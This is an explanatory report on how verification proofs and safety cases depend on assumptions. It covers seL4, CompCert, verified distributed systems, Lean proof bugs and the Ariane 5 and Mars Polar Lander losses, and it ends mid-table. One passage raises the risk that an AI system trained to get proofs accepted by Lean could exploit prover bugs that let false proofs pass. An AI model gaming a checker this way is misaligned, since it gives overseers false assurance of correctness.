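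The researchers also tried EPIcuRus on the component that controls which way a satellite points. The engineers' assumption for one requirement was a ten-term formula that combined the satellite's rotation with the momentum of its reaction wheels. EPIcuRus could produce something close to this formula, but the model checker couldn't prove that the result was sufficient. When the researchers prioritized proof, the tool found a simpler and more restrictive assumption in about six hours. An auditor may therefore have to choose between an assumption that is proven sufficient but rules out many harmless conditions and a more accurate one supported only by tests.

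*Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic, 2020) replaces the proof with a search for counterexamples. For a model of a car's automatic transmission, its method took 28 seconds to learn a throttle limit that keeps the engine below 4,500 rpm and the car below 120 mph. The learned rule classified 98% of the test cases correctly, so it summarized the simulations well but was not a guarantee.

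In another test, the researchers built a model that misbehaved if its second input went negative within 3 seconds of the first. The method learned a limit of 5 seconds, perhaps because the training data had no examples between 3 and 5 seconds. This error was safe because it made the assumption stricter than necessary, but gaps in the data could also cause the method to miss a dangerous input.

An inferred assumption describes what the component needs, but someone still has to check whether the environment provides it. The methods can also infer assumptions only about quantities that vary in the model. If a simulated car always drives on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, the methods can't infer an assumption about ice, however many simulations are run.

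## What does an assumption register record?

An assumption register is a maintained list of assumptions that no component discharges, such as the brake controller's assumption about friction. That assumption can fail on a cold morning, long after the engineers have finished the proof, so somebody has to keep track of it. Each entry records why the engineers believe the assumption, who is responsible for it and which claims depend on it.

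### A completed entry

An entry for the friction assumption might look like this (the test results, temperature limit and job title are fictional):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A-07 |
| Statement | The friction coefficient between tyres and road is at least 0.4 whenever the car brakes fully |
| Formal clause | μ ≥ 0.4, in the assumption of the brake controller's contract |
| Claims that depend on it | From 20 m/s, the car stops within 52 m of the braking point |
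| Justification | 60 braking tests on wet asphalt with worn tyres; lowest result 0.47 |
| Owner | Head of fleet operations |
| Conditions of validity | Asphalt roads; road surface above 3 °C; the tyre model in the tests |
| Monitoring | The car estimates friction during ordinary braking and alerts the owner to any value below 0.45 |
| Consequence if false | At μ = 0.2 the car needs about 102 m, and passes the 52 m mark at about 14 m/s (50 km/h) |

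An observation must be able to contradict the statement. In their survey of assumptions, Li and colleagues left out statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably" because nothing would count as a violation. They also require that an assumption can be true.

The formal clause and the dependent claims are trace links. If the assumption turns out to be false, an auditor can follow them to every claim that has lost its support. The conditions of validity show when the justification applies. A manager who wants to run the cars in a colder city can see that nobody tested them there.

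The owner of an assumption should be someone who can find out that it has failed and act on it. For the friction assumption "μ ≥ 0.4", that should be the person who chooses the winter routes rather than the programmer who wrote it.

Basir, Denney and Fischer, in *Building Heterogeneous Safety Cases for Automatically Generated Code*, put part of a register entry in a file that their verification tool, AutoCert, can read. AutoCert checks spacecraft guidance code generated by another program. Each assumption is a formula with optional fields for an identifier, a plain-English version, a justification and context. AutoCert copies this text into a safety case. It also works out which components contribute to each requirement and which assumptions those components need, so engineers don't have to maintain the links by hand.

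Two of their entries show why an auditor should compare each justification with its formula. One assumes that the subsystem tracking the spacecraft's orientation is active, with the justification that the analysis considers only the nominal case. That explains why the engineers limited the analysis, but it isn't evidence that the subsystem will be active when the spacecraft needs it. The other entry declares that the number 7.29212 × 10⁻⁵, which matches the Earth's rotation rate in radians per second, is an angular velocity. Its justification is that five decimal places are accurate enough, but the formula specifies only the kind of quantity, not the precision required. The file format has no fields for an owner, monitoring or consequences.

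### Assumptions in Common Criteria evaluations

Customers can rarely inspect the code of the security software they buy, but an independent team can evaluate it for them under an international standard, the Common Criteria. The evaluators work from a document that lists the threats to counter, the security policies to enforce and the assumptions about where people will use the product. Two of the example assumptions in Common Criteria (2022) are that users will not write down their passwords and that nobody will connect the product to an untrusted network.

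These assumptions may concern only the product's surroundings, because the evaluators take them as true and don't test them. An assumption about the product itself would let the vendor assume what the evaluation should establish. Each assumption must trace to at least one objective for the operating environment, and the document must show why meeting those objectives would make the assumption true. For example, the assumption that users have enough training could trace to the objective that the environment shall ensure they receive it. In Jackson's terms, the link turns an indicative statement into an optative one that the customer must fulfil.

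The evaluators check that the links are complete and the justifications adequate, and they may notice that an assumption is unrealistic for that type of product. Because they don't visit the customer's offices, only the customer can check whether the assumptions hold there, and the customer must read them first. Some assumptions are hard for people to meet. For example, Common Criteria's *Errata / Interpretation for CC:2022* (2025) repeats a note that evaluations typically assume administrators follow the product's policies at all times.

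### The Windows 2000 evaluation

In October 2002 Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had received a Common Criteria certificate at Evaluation Assurance Level 4. The levels run from 1 to 7 and indicate how confident a customer can be that a product meets its stated requirements. Microsoft promoted the result heavily, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003). Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation* lists the exact software the certificate covered, which was three editions, each with Service Pack 3 and one numbered hotfix.

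The requirements came mainly from a standard set, the Controlled Access Protection Profile. It assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection only against inadvertent or casual attempts to breach security. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Shapiro took this to mean that customers should not connect the computer to the Internet, use email, or install software unless they trusted its developer completely. People did all three on ordinary office computers, so the certificate gave little assurance about ordinary use.

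Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, wrote *Windows 2000 declared secure* (2002) because so many people had asked him what the certificate meant. The profile didn't make the answer easy to find, since another passage described the intended environment as having a "moderate" level of risk. Shapiro called that word very unfortunate and blamed a habit of modestly exaggerating how effective the levels were. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) still reminded readers to keep the profile's assumptions in mind, including one that no computer on the public Internet can satisfy, that the whole network operates under the same constraints and within a single management domain.

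Shapiro conceded that no more complete profile for operating systems existed at the time, and that commercial Unix systems did no better on this point. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, thought Shapiro was broadly right, but complained that people often misunderstand and overstate what an evaluation level implies about security. These are specialists' impressions, not a survey of buyers. Still, many people who cared about the certificate apparently hadn't taken in the assumption, even though it was stated in plain English in a public document. The advertised result was a single number, which a customer could repeat without ever seeing the assumption.

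### Railway application conditions

The European railway signalling standard EN 50129 (NEN, 2018) requires every safety case to list its safety-related application conditions, which are the rules and constraints that people must observe when they use the equipment. The list must also include any conditions from the safety cases of related systems that remain unfulfilled.

Suppose the maker of a signal actuator has shown that it is safe up to 1,800 m above sea level, the normal maximum altitude for equipment according to the standard. The maker also relies on technicians to replace a seal every five years.

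1. The actuator's safety case lists both conditions.
2. Another company uses the actuator in an interlocking, the system that stops signals from allowing conflicting train movements. It designs the interlocking for a whole class of stations and doesn't know where they will be, so it copies both conditions into its own safety case.
3. The team that installs the interlocking at one station finds that the site is at 600 m, which discharges the condition about altitude. It passes the condition about the seal to the maintenance department.

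The final safety case must contain evidence that every condition has either been met or been passed to the right people in operation and maintenance. An unmet condition therefore moves up from one safety case to the next, much as an undischarged assumption does when engineers compose contracts, except that each recipient must account for it. An independent assessor reports on safety, and the railway company decides whether to accept the system. After handover, the operator must follow the procedures.

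National regulators may check as well. O'Sullivan, in *Checklist for evaluation of a Project Safety Case*, sets out what Ireland's rail regulator looks for. Every chapter of a safety case must detail its constraints, dependencies, assumptions and caveats, and the project must explain how it manages application conditions. The applicant must also have an expert review the case before submitting it. BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026) is the British version of a newer edition, which keeps the sections on safety case structure and on dependencies between safety cases. The 2018 edition remains available in Britain until May 2029.

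This system can create a lot of work. Bitsch, Feucht and Gough (2009), in *Safety-Related Application Conditions*, warn that the conditions easily cause difficulties for the people who have to follow them. The problem grows as railways buy signalling in modules from different suppliers, so Bitsch and Gough (2012), in *Safety-related Application Conditions*, want clear safety boundaries between the modules. A supplier can save design effort by exporting a condition instead of removing the need for it. If many suppliers do this, the maintenance department may receive more conditions than it can reliably follow.

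### Assumptions in safety-case diagrams

A list of assumptions may not show an auditor where the argument uses each one. Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing safety cases as diagrams, attaches each assumption to a claim or a reasoning step. Claims go in rectangles, reasoning steps in parallelograms, references to evidence in circles and assumptions in ovals marked "A". SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". An assumption applies to the whole argument beneath the claim or step it is attached to. The author doesn't repeat it lower down, so someone who reviews only a lower branch has to look higher in the diagram to find it.

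In one of the standard's examples, the reasoning step is an argument by elimination of all hazards, and the attached assumption is that engineers have identified all credible hazards. If they eliminated 12 hazards but missed a thirteenth, the 12 lower claims would still be true and well supported. The argument would fail only at the step from those claims to the conclusion that the system is safe, which is where the assumption appears in the diagram.

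The core notation doesn't let an author attach evidence or a justification to an assumption. An author who has evidence can turn the assumption into a claim and support it. An auditor can therefore use the assumption ovals as a list of everything the argument takes for granted, but nobody in particular has to check them. Independent assessors and certification authorities are among the intended readers, and each reader decides whether the argument is convincing. The standard recommends that reviewers look for counter-arguments.

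### Which assumptions researchers write down

Li and colleagues' survey gives a rough idea of what a register compiled by engineers from published proofs would contain. Its 104 papers, from 2014 to 2024, cover control (36), verification (43) and checking systems while they run (25). Besides the 423 assumptions, the researchers extracted 321 guarantees and recorded which assumptions supported which guarantees.

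They express the role of an assumption in one formula:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (w, e, m, x ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

Here m is the model, x is the material engineers used when designing or verifying the system (such as training data), w is the real system, and e is its operating conditions. The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". If the model satisfies the guarantee Ĝ, and the assumption A holds for the model and the real system together, then the real system satisfies the corresponding guarantee G.

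For the brake controller, m is the stopping-distance equation and Ĝ is the proof's conclusion that the modelled car stops within 52 m. A includes the claims that the real road provides enough friction and that the real car follows the equation. The formula holds only if A contains every claim needed to apply the proof's conclusion to the real car.

Li and colleagues assigned 637 labels to the assumptions, since one assumption could belong to several types:

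| Type | Share of labels | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | how the model simplifies the system (35.5%); how well it fits the real one (14.3%); neural networks (about 4%) |
| External constraints | 19.0% | simulators, risk maps and other outside resources (10.0%); the environment and other agents (7.1%); human behaviour and faults (about 2%) |
| Physical | 18.7% | permitted starting and operating states (6.0%); physical dynamics, actuators and timing (about 13%) |
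| Interface and estimation | 8.5% | sensing and perception |

Safety was the most common type of guarantee, yet perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions supporting safety than of those supporting feasibility or performance. Many papers seem to take accurate sensors for granted. One exception assumed that at most k of any m consecutive measurements go missing. That would make a good register entry because a monitor can count the missing measurements.

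Papers also contained little about neural networks, even when the system included one. They usually treated the network as an ordinary smooth function. The few explicit assumptions mostly concerned properties set during training, such as a limit on how sharply the output can change with the input. If such a guarantee fails in practice, an engineer may be unable to tell whether the network was responsible.

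The survey may exaggerate these gaps. Its search favoured papers on modelling and verification, some authors may have cut assumptions to save space, and it may have counted assumptions about sensors or networks under the broad "simplifies the system" label. Li and colleagues also caution that deployed systems may have better records than published papers.

They recommend that researchers state which starting states a guarantee covers, what it needs from sensors and networks, and how the result changes as those conditions get worse. For uncertain quantities, they suggest this form:

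Pr_D[Pr_Ω[guarantee] ≥ 1 − α] ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is about what happens in use, and the outer one is about whether the engineers' sample happened to be favourable. For the friction entry, if more than 5% of full braking events had friction below 0.4, the chance of 60 independent tests all staying above it would be less than 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The tests therefore support the claim, with 95% confidence, that friction is at least 0.4 in at least 95% of braking events under the same conditions, but the contract's assumption is that friction is at least 0.4 in every one.

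## What do seL4 and other verified systems assume, and have those assumptions held?

In 2009 the developers of the seL4 kernel, the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the processor, finished a proof that its C code behaves as its specification describes. People have used seL4 for more than a decade, so anyone can compare the developers' published assumptions with what has gone wrong.

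### The seL4 list

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* has seven items:

| Item | What the proofs assume |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines (on ARM processors), mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct |
| Hardware | Nobody has tampered with it, it runs within its operating conditions, and it behaves as the formal model predicts |
| Cache and address-translation management | The assembly code manages both correctly, and this has no effect on the kernel's behaviour |
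| Boot code | About 1,200 unproved lines leave the kernel in a consistent starting state |
| Virtual memory | Memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel runs |
| Direct memory access (DMA) | No device writes to memory by itself, or any device that does so behaves properly |
| Information side channels | The hardware model includes every channel through which information could leak |

The developers report that the assumptions about cache and address translation are written in formal logic in the proofs. They describe the other assumptions in English. The DMA assumption makes users responsible for ensuring that someone verifies the driver of any device that uses DMA.

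Virtual memory determines which physical location an address refers to, so a mistake in it could change what the kernel itself reads. The proofs assume that the kernel's memory is well behaved, and the developers justify this by proving conditions that the kernel must meet. However, nothing guarantees that the set of conditions is complete, and the developers write that "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".

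The side-channel assumption is known to be false. The model leaves out timing, for example, so one program might learn another's secret by measuring how long an operation takes. The assumption affects only the confidentiality proof, which therefore covers only the channels in the model.

The developers also assume that their logic is consistent and that the proof assistant Isabelle checked the proof correctly. They leave these off the list because they consider them a different kind of assumption. They advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about the seven listed items, because those are much more likely to cause problems.

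### How the list has changed

*seL4*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, lists four assumptions behind the original proof: that the C compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct. The compiler assumption included the claim that the researchers' formal model of C matched the language standard.

Binary verification later removed the compiler and linker from the list of assumptions. An automatic tool checks that the machine code matches the model of the C program used in the earlier proof. Because the C model is now only an intermediate step, it no longer matters whether the researchers read the C standard correctly. The check works only on some processors and with suitable compiler settings. It also relies on two solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, that give less assurance than Isabelle.

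The list grew when the confidentiality proof added the side-channel assumption. DMA was not among the original four assumptions, but it appears in an archived later version of the list, Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, with a note that work was under way to remove the assumption. The current list still includes DMA and adds a warning that on some processors a driver could halt the system by writing to a read-only hardware register.

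The archived version also assumed hardware "working according to specification", while the current one assumes hardware that works as the formal model predicts. The new wording is more accurate, because a processor can meet its specification and still do something the model leaves out.

### Where seL4's assumptions failed

seL4's developers report no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009. Over the same period, they found small defects in every class of unverified code in the verified configurations, including hardware assumptions, compiler assumptions and boot code. By their own account, then, at least three kinds of listed assumption have been false at some point.

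Murray and van Oorschot (2018) describe one failure in detail. In 2012 researchers finished proving that seL4 could stop information passing between programs that should not communicate. They warned that the proof could miss a channel if the kernel were ported to a processor with extra registers that it neither read nor cleared. Within a month, Anna Lyons found such a channel on ARMv6, the platform for which the researchers had already verified the kernel.

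The processor records whether a program has reserved a memory location for exclusive use. The kernel did not clear this record when it switched between programs, so one program could conceivably use it to signal to another. The hardware model omitted the record because the kernel never used it. The researchers had listed the general weakness, but not specifically enough for an auditor to know where to look. They later searched for similar gaps by proving a confidentiality property about a more detailed model of the processor.

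Row-hammer attacks violate a more basic hardware assumption in formal models, that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. An attacker accesses one part of a memory chip so often that bits change in a neighbouring part. The assumption that "the hardware works correctly" covers this case, but few readers would think of it from that wording.

Murray and van Oorschot also point out that the confidentiality theorem required users to disable device interrupts, the signals a device sends when it needs attention. They call this a severe restriction for many users. The seven-item list doesn't mention interrupts, so an auditor needs to read the theorem as well.

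### The CompCert list

CompCert is a compiler that turns C programs into assembly code. Its developers proved in Coq (now Rocq) that if compilation succeeds and the program does nothing that the C standard leaves undefined, the assembly code has the same observable behaviour. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examined what this proof leaves out:

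| Trusted part | What has to hold | Faults reported |
|---|---|---|
| Coq | Its logic is consistent, it checks proofs correctly, and it exports the compiler's code correctly | None known to affect CompCert |
| Front end and formal model of C | They match the C standard and what programmers expect | A few, mostly in unusual programs |
| Final expansion and printing of instructions | The printed text matches the instructions in the proof | Most of the bugs |
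| Assembler and linker | They turn the text into the right machine code | None |
| Calling conventions | Other compilers pass values between functions in the same way | None, but nobody has checked this formally |
| Memory allocation | A request for memory never fails | False, but with no known harm |

One CompCert bug affected the code for copying memory on four processor families. The compiler incorrectly tested whether two registers were the same, and produced wrong code without warning.

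In other cases the specification itself was wrong. Some instructions in CompCert's assembly model expand into several real ones that overwrite extra registers, and the specification has to list those registers. The list was incomplete for three processor families. This apparently did no harm, because CompCert kept nothing important in the unlisted registers. But a developer could have added an optimisation that used them, proved it correct and released a compiler that produced faulty programs.

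Monniaux and Boulmé found no bugs caused by the axioms that connect CompCert to outside code or by Coq's code extraction, although academics give both a lot of attention. They recommend systematically testing the dull code that prints assembly instructions.

They also quote CompCert's manual, which says of calling conventions only that the compiler "attempts to generate object code that respects the Application Binary Interface", the rules that let separately compiled functions work together. The manual lists known differences from other compilers, but people wrote that list without a formal analysis.

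The proofs of two verified products may not be compatible either. Gernot Heiser, seL4's lead designer, argued against relying on the verified compiler CompCert to compile seL4 because the two projects use different logics and might interpret C differently.

Users can still act on CompCert's list. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes nuclear plant safety software that its developers compile with CompCert, strictly avoiding the compiler's unproved extensions.

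### Random tests of compilers

Csmith generates random C programs. Its developers compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. The Csmith study, published in 2011, found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 bugs in CompCert, according to *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017).

Six bugs in CompCert's unverified front end, which is on Monniaux and Boulmé's list, made the compiler silently produce wrong code. CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proof to cover more of the front end.

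Another fault got past CompCert's proof because the formal model of the PowerPC processor didn't limit the size of an instruction's offset. The real instruction has 16 bits for this number, enough for values from –32,768 to 32,767, but CompCert produced one with the offset –44,432. The developers had relied on the assembler to reject oversized values, and it rejected this one. Monniaux and Boulmé report that a similar mistake later appeared in CompCert for another processor, and caution that an assembler might not catch every wrong value.

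As of early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith found no wrong-code errors, after six years of processor time. seL4's developers cite this result as evidence that proofs work in practice.

### Sixteen bugs in verified distributed systems

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months examining three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on several computers that must keep their data consistent. The verified code reaches the network and disk through a thin layer of unverified code, which the researchers call the shim.

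They found 16 bugs and described the assumption behind each, but did not classify the assumptions as listed or unlisted. The last column below gives that classification, based on their descriptions. "In general" means that only a broad assumption, such as "the shim is correct", covers the bug.

| Bugs | What had to be true | Listed? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in Chapar's communication between servers | The network delivers each message once and intact | Yes, in the formal model |
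| 4 in Verdi's communication | The shim reads whole requests, keeps commands separate and handles large messages | In general |
| 3 in Verdi's crash recovery | Crashes and file errors don't leave saved data incomplete | In general |
| 1 in Verdi's generated code | The program never runs out of memory for nested function calls | No |
| 1 in IronFleet's specification | The specification requires each request to take effect only once | No |
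| 1 in a Chapar client | A check tests the condition that its author intended | In general |
| 3 in IronFleet's verification tools | The tools run, and report a failure when the prover fails | In general |

The three Chapar communication bugs show that a team can break an assumption it has written down. Chapar's developers replied that their guarantee holds if the communication properties in their model hold. That is correct, but Chapar sent its messages over UDP, which can lose or duplicate them. The developers suggested several fixes, including not using UDP.

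The memory bug is harder to blame on a faulty component. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another tried to list the missed requests using a function generated from verified code. The function called itself so many times that the server running it crashed. The proof did not cover how much memory the function would need.

Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the IronFleet specification bug by changing seven lines to disable the code that ignores duplicate requests. The altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include this property. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

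One of the tool bugs could have misled anyone who relied on IronFleet's proofs. If the prover crashed, the build program could report success, even for a program that contained a false assertion.

Fonseca and colleagues looked for protocol bugs in the verified distributed systems and found none, whereas one year of bug reports from four unverified systems included 12. They warn against comparing the totals directly because the unverified systems are larger and have many more users.

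### Defects reported in 2026

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order bug that caused real decryption failures in the encryption that the messaging app Signal uses.

Cryspen, the company behind libcrux, had disclosed much of this risk in general terms in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. It explains that not all of libcrux is verified, that the code repository documents which parts are, and that the library relies on compiler intrinsics, functions that give direct access to processor instructions. When a fault in the intrinsics layer produced wrong results, people disagreed about whether it counted against the verified library. Symbolic Software (2026), where Kobeissi works, conceded that blaming the intrinsics was technically accurate, but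 argued that the distinction made no difference to people with affected systems.

The other four vulnerabilities were inside the verified boundary, according to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) later counted 16 vulnerabilities across six projects, including wrong formal specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms as well as bugs in unverified code. A list of unverified modules would not lead an auditor to the first three kinds of fault. Cryspen co-founder Karthikeyan Bhargavan, quoted by flyingpenguin, conceded that "we did not do great with these advisories". This answers the complaint about how the company disclosed the faults, but not the one about the proofs.

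*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) lists more specific assumptions for a different set of cryptographic code. Users must trust two translation programs, Lean's proof checker, some compiled proof procedures, and axioms about intrinsics that the researchers copied from hardware vendors' documents. They must also trust that the theorems express the intended behaviour and that callers meet the preconditions. The proofs do not cover side-channel leaks at the source-code level.

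A file-compression program written in Lean had two faults that its proof did not cover. An AI system had converted the zlib compression library to Lean and proved that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, provided the original fits within a size limit. The theorem, which Lean (2026) presents in full, does not cover a file that an attacker has written by hand.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports two faults found by testing the program with large numbers of unusual inputs. One let an attacker make the program stop working, which the post attributes to a missing specification. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program needs. The runtime is part of the trusted computing base, so the general assumption that this base is correct covers the overflow. The missing specification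 was not on any list of assumptions, because nobody had stated the requirement. In bumbledraven's forum thread about the post (2026), one reader objected to its title because neither fault was in the proved code.

Other faults affected Lean itself. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in every stable version up to 4.33.1 that made a very short false proof of the theorem appear to pass. Lean's developers fixed it in the next version. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) reports a problem with proofs that use compiled code. Lean does not check that the compiled code matches the current definitions, so the researchers were able to prove a contradiction using an out-of-date copy. They prevented this in their own work by naming each directory after a hash of its contents, and produced a second proof that avoids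 compiled code.

All these faults fall under the assumption that the prover works, which seL4's developers consider very unlikely to fail. Monniaux and Boulmé argue similarly for CompCert, partly on the grounds that its developers would not deliberately exploit a bug in Coq. That reason is weaker when an AI system writes the proof and its training rewards any proof that Lean accepts. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes an older Lean bug that let a proof command report success without a properly checked theorem, and recommends the strictest possible checking during such training.

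*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) argues that automated proof has only hidden the need for trust behind more software. But people can recheck a Lean proof with several independently written checkers, so they do not have to rely on one program.

### How much does the list narrow the review?

seL4's developers claim that an exhaustive list of assumptions massively reduces the work needed to trust a system. Instead of many thousands of lines of code, a reviewer can examine a few pieces that are small, specific and easy to understand.

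The proof removes a difficult part of the review. When Klein and colleagues compared the C code with their detailed specification, the proof exposed 160 bugs, only 16 of which had been found by testing, early use and static analysis. The known faults since then have been in parts the proof did not cover.

The remaining pieces are larger than the seven-item list suggests. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer must also read the specification. In the original project, the specification was 4,900 lines long, which with 1,200 lines of boot code and 600 of assembly made about 6,700 lines to review. The whole kernel had 9,300 lines of C and assembly. The comparison is a little unfair to seL4, since a reviewer of any kernel must learn what the code should do. But Murray and van Oorschot report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in formal verification, needed about a week to understand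 the main theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it.

The items also differ greatly in how hard they are to check. An expert can read 340 lines of assembly. To check that hardware matches a formal model, the expert has to understand the model and compare it with real chips. One model of the ARM instruction set that Murray and van Oorschot examined has about 7,000 lines.

Testing can catch many of the bugs in software interfaces. Fonseca and colleagues found that the faulty interface components were usually only a few hundred lines long. They built a toolkit that duplicates network packets, interrupts disk writes and checks whether the verification tools reject bad programs. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs without testing any of the verified code.

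## How have wrong or missing assumptions caused accidents?

The faults in verified software mostly ended in a patch. Official investigators have found similar gaps behind the loss of a rocket, a Mars lander and two airliners, and their reports show in some detail what the engineers had assumed and where they had written it down. For an auditor who follows trace links, an assumption can fail in four ways:

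| How the assumption failed | What the auditor would find |
|---|---|
| Unstated | Nothing, because nobody wrote it down |
| Stated but not linked | The assumption in one document, and code or a claim elsewhere that depends on it without pointing to it |
| Linked but never validated | A complete link that leads to weak evidence or none |
| True once, later outdated | A complete link and good evidence, but about an earlier system or different conditions |

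One assumption can fail in several of these ways at once, as the assumption about landing gear load may have in the Warsaw accident.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up less than 40 seconds after its main engine received the command to start. The trouble began in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) sets out what happened:

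1. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the unit's software tried to convert a 64-bit number, BH (for "horizontal bias"), into a 16-bit integer. A signed 16-bit integer can't exceed 32,767, and BH was too large.
2. The conversion failed, and the unit shut down its processor, as its specification required.
3. The backup unit couldn't take over. It ran the same software and had stopped for the same reason less than a tenth of a second earlier.
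4. The main computer treated the failed unit's diagnostic message as flight data, and swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from the airflow, and the aerodynamic loads tore it apart.

BH indicates how precisely the unit has aligned itself while the rocket is on the ground, and it served no purpose in flight. The software kept calculating it for about 40 seconds after lift-off because of a requirement more than ten years old. On earlier Ariane rockets, continuing the calculation let the launch team restart a countdown that had stopped in the last few seconds, without repeating an alignment that takes at least 45 minutes. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 has a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the rocket could share software with its predecessor.

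Engineers had looked for this kind of failure and found seven variables whose conversion could go wrong. They protected four of them. They left the other three, including BH, unprotected because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and believed these variables were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

The assumption held on Ariane 4, whose trajectory kept BH well within the limit, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification. The assumption was outdated, and it had never been well supported. When the engineers decided to leave BH unprotected, they hadn't fully worked out what values it could reach after lift-off,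 even on Ariane 4.

The board also found no reference in the source code to a justification for the assumption, although partners at several contractual levels had agreed to it. It judged that the volume of documentation left the assumption "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". The board's foreword praised the project for the completeness and traceability of its documents, so good traceability across a project evidently doesn't guarantee that a critical assumption is linked to its justification.

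ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* lists 14 changes. Part of the fifth is to identify all implicit assumptions in the code and its justification documents about values from the equipment, and to check them against the restrictions on the equipment's use. Others call for trajectory data in specifications, better ways to keep code consistent with its justifications, and outside reviewers who judge the substance of an argument instead of checking that someone has verified it.

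The board also wanted every mission-critical device to come with a declaration of its limits, which would have exposed the conflict with the Ariane 5 trajectory. Such a declaration is similar to the application conditions that railway suppliers attach to their equipment. For example, if the supplier had written "BH must stay below 32,768 for 40 seconds after lift-off", the rocket's designers could have checked that limit against the trajectory.

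A test could have found the fault even without a traceability link. The project had planned to use the real units in its full-flight simulations, but in 1992 it decided to replace them with software stand-ins. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

### Was it a software error?

The board attributed the loss to specification and design errors in the unit's software. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, rejected that diagnosis and attributed the loss to faults in capturing the rocket's requirements and in designing and sizing the computing system as a whole.

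He starts from the fact that horizontal velocity is a physical quantity that comes from outside the computer. Programmers can choose the range of a purely internal variable, but someone who understands the rocket's flight has to supply the range of a variable that depends on velocity. Nobody gave the programmers that range. If the designers had built the same conversion into a chip with the same 16-bit limit, the rocket would have failed in the same way, and the board would presumably have blamed the hardware. The rocket would also have failed if engineers had proved every module correct against its specification.

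Le Lann found that the backup arrangement also relied on two implicit assumptions, that at most one unit would fail and that a failing unit would go silent. A second identical unit protects against a random hardware fault, but not against a mistake that both copies share. Instead of going silent, the failed unit sent the diagnostic message that the main computer misread.

He is clearly right about the proof. In terms of W, S ⊢ R, the unit met S, and the false statement was in W. But he disagrees with the board less than he suggests, because the board also criticised the missing trajectory data and recommended adding it. He proposed a method, of a kind he was developing himself, in which engineers prove the design and dimensions of the whole system before anyone implements a module. The method still depends on somebody listing horizontal velocity among the external variables.

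The disagreement affects where a trace link should lead. A link from the line of code to its justification would have taken an auditor to the claim of a large safety margin. Only a careful auditor would then have asked which trajectory the claim applied to, rather than just recording that a justification existed. If the link had been required to continue to the flight data behind the margin, even a careless auditor would have found it hard to miss that there was no such data.

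### Mars Polar Lander

Controllers lost contact with NASA's Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, as planned, shortly before it entered the Martian atmosphere, and never heard from it again. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concluded that the software had very probably shut down the descent engines too early, but couldn't rule out other causes because the lander sent no data during its descent. *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team* mentions several other possible causes, including the parachute coming down on top of the lander.

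Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so the software cut them as soon as one sensor indicated contact on two consecutive readings, 10 milliseconds apart. Unfortunately, the sensors also tended to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. JPL's investigators reconstructed the probable sequence:

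1. At about 1,500 metres the legs unfold, and a false signal lasts long enough for two readings. The software sets that leg's touchdown indicator to "true".
2. The signal ends, but the software doesn't reset the indicator.
3. At 40 metres the software checks for faulty sensors by looking for any that are still signalling contact. None are, so it marks them all as healthy.
4. It then enables engine shutdown, finds a healthy sensor whose indicator is "true", and cuts the engines.

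The lander would have been descending at about 13 metres per second and would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second (50 miles per hour).

The system engineers had written a rule that should have prevented this. The investigators compared their requirements with the ones the programmers received:

| System requirement | Software requirement |
|---|---|
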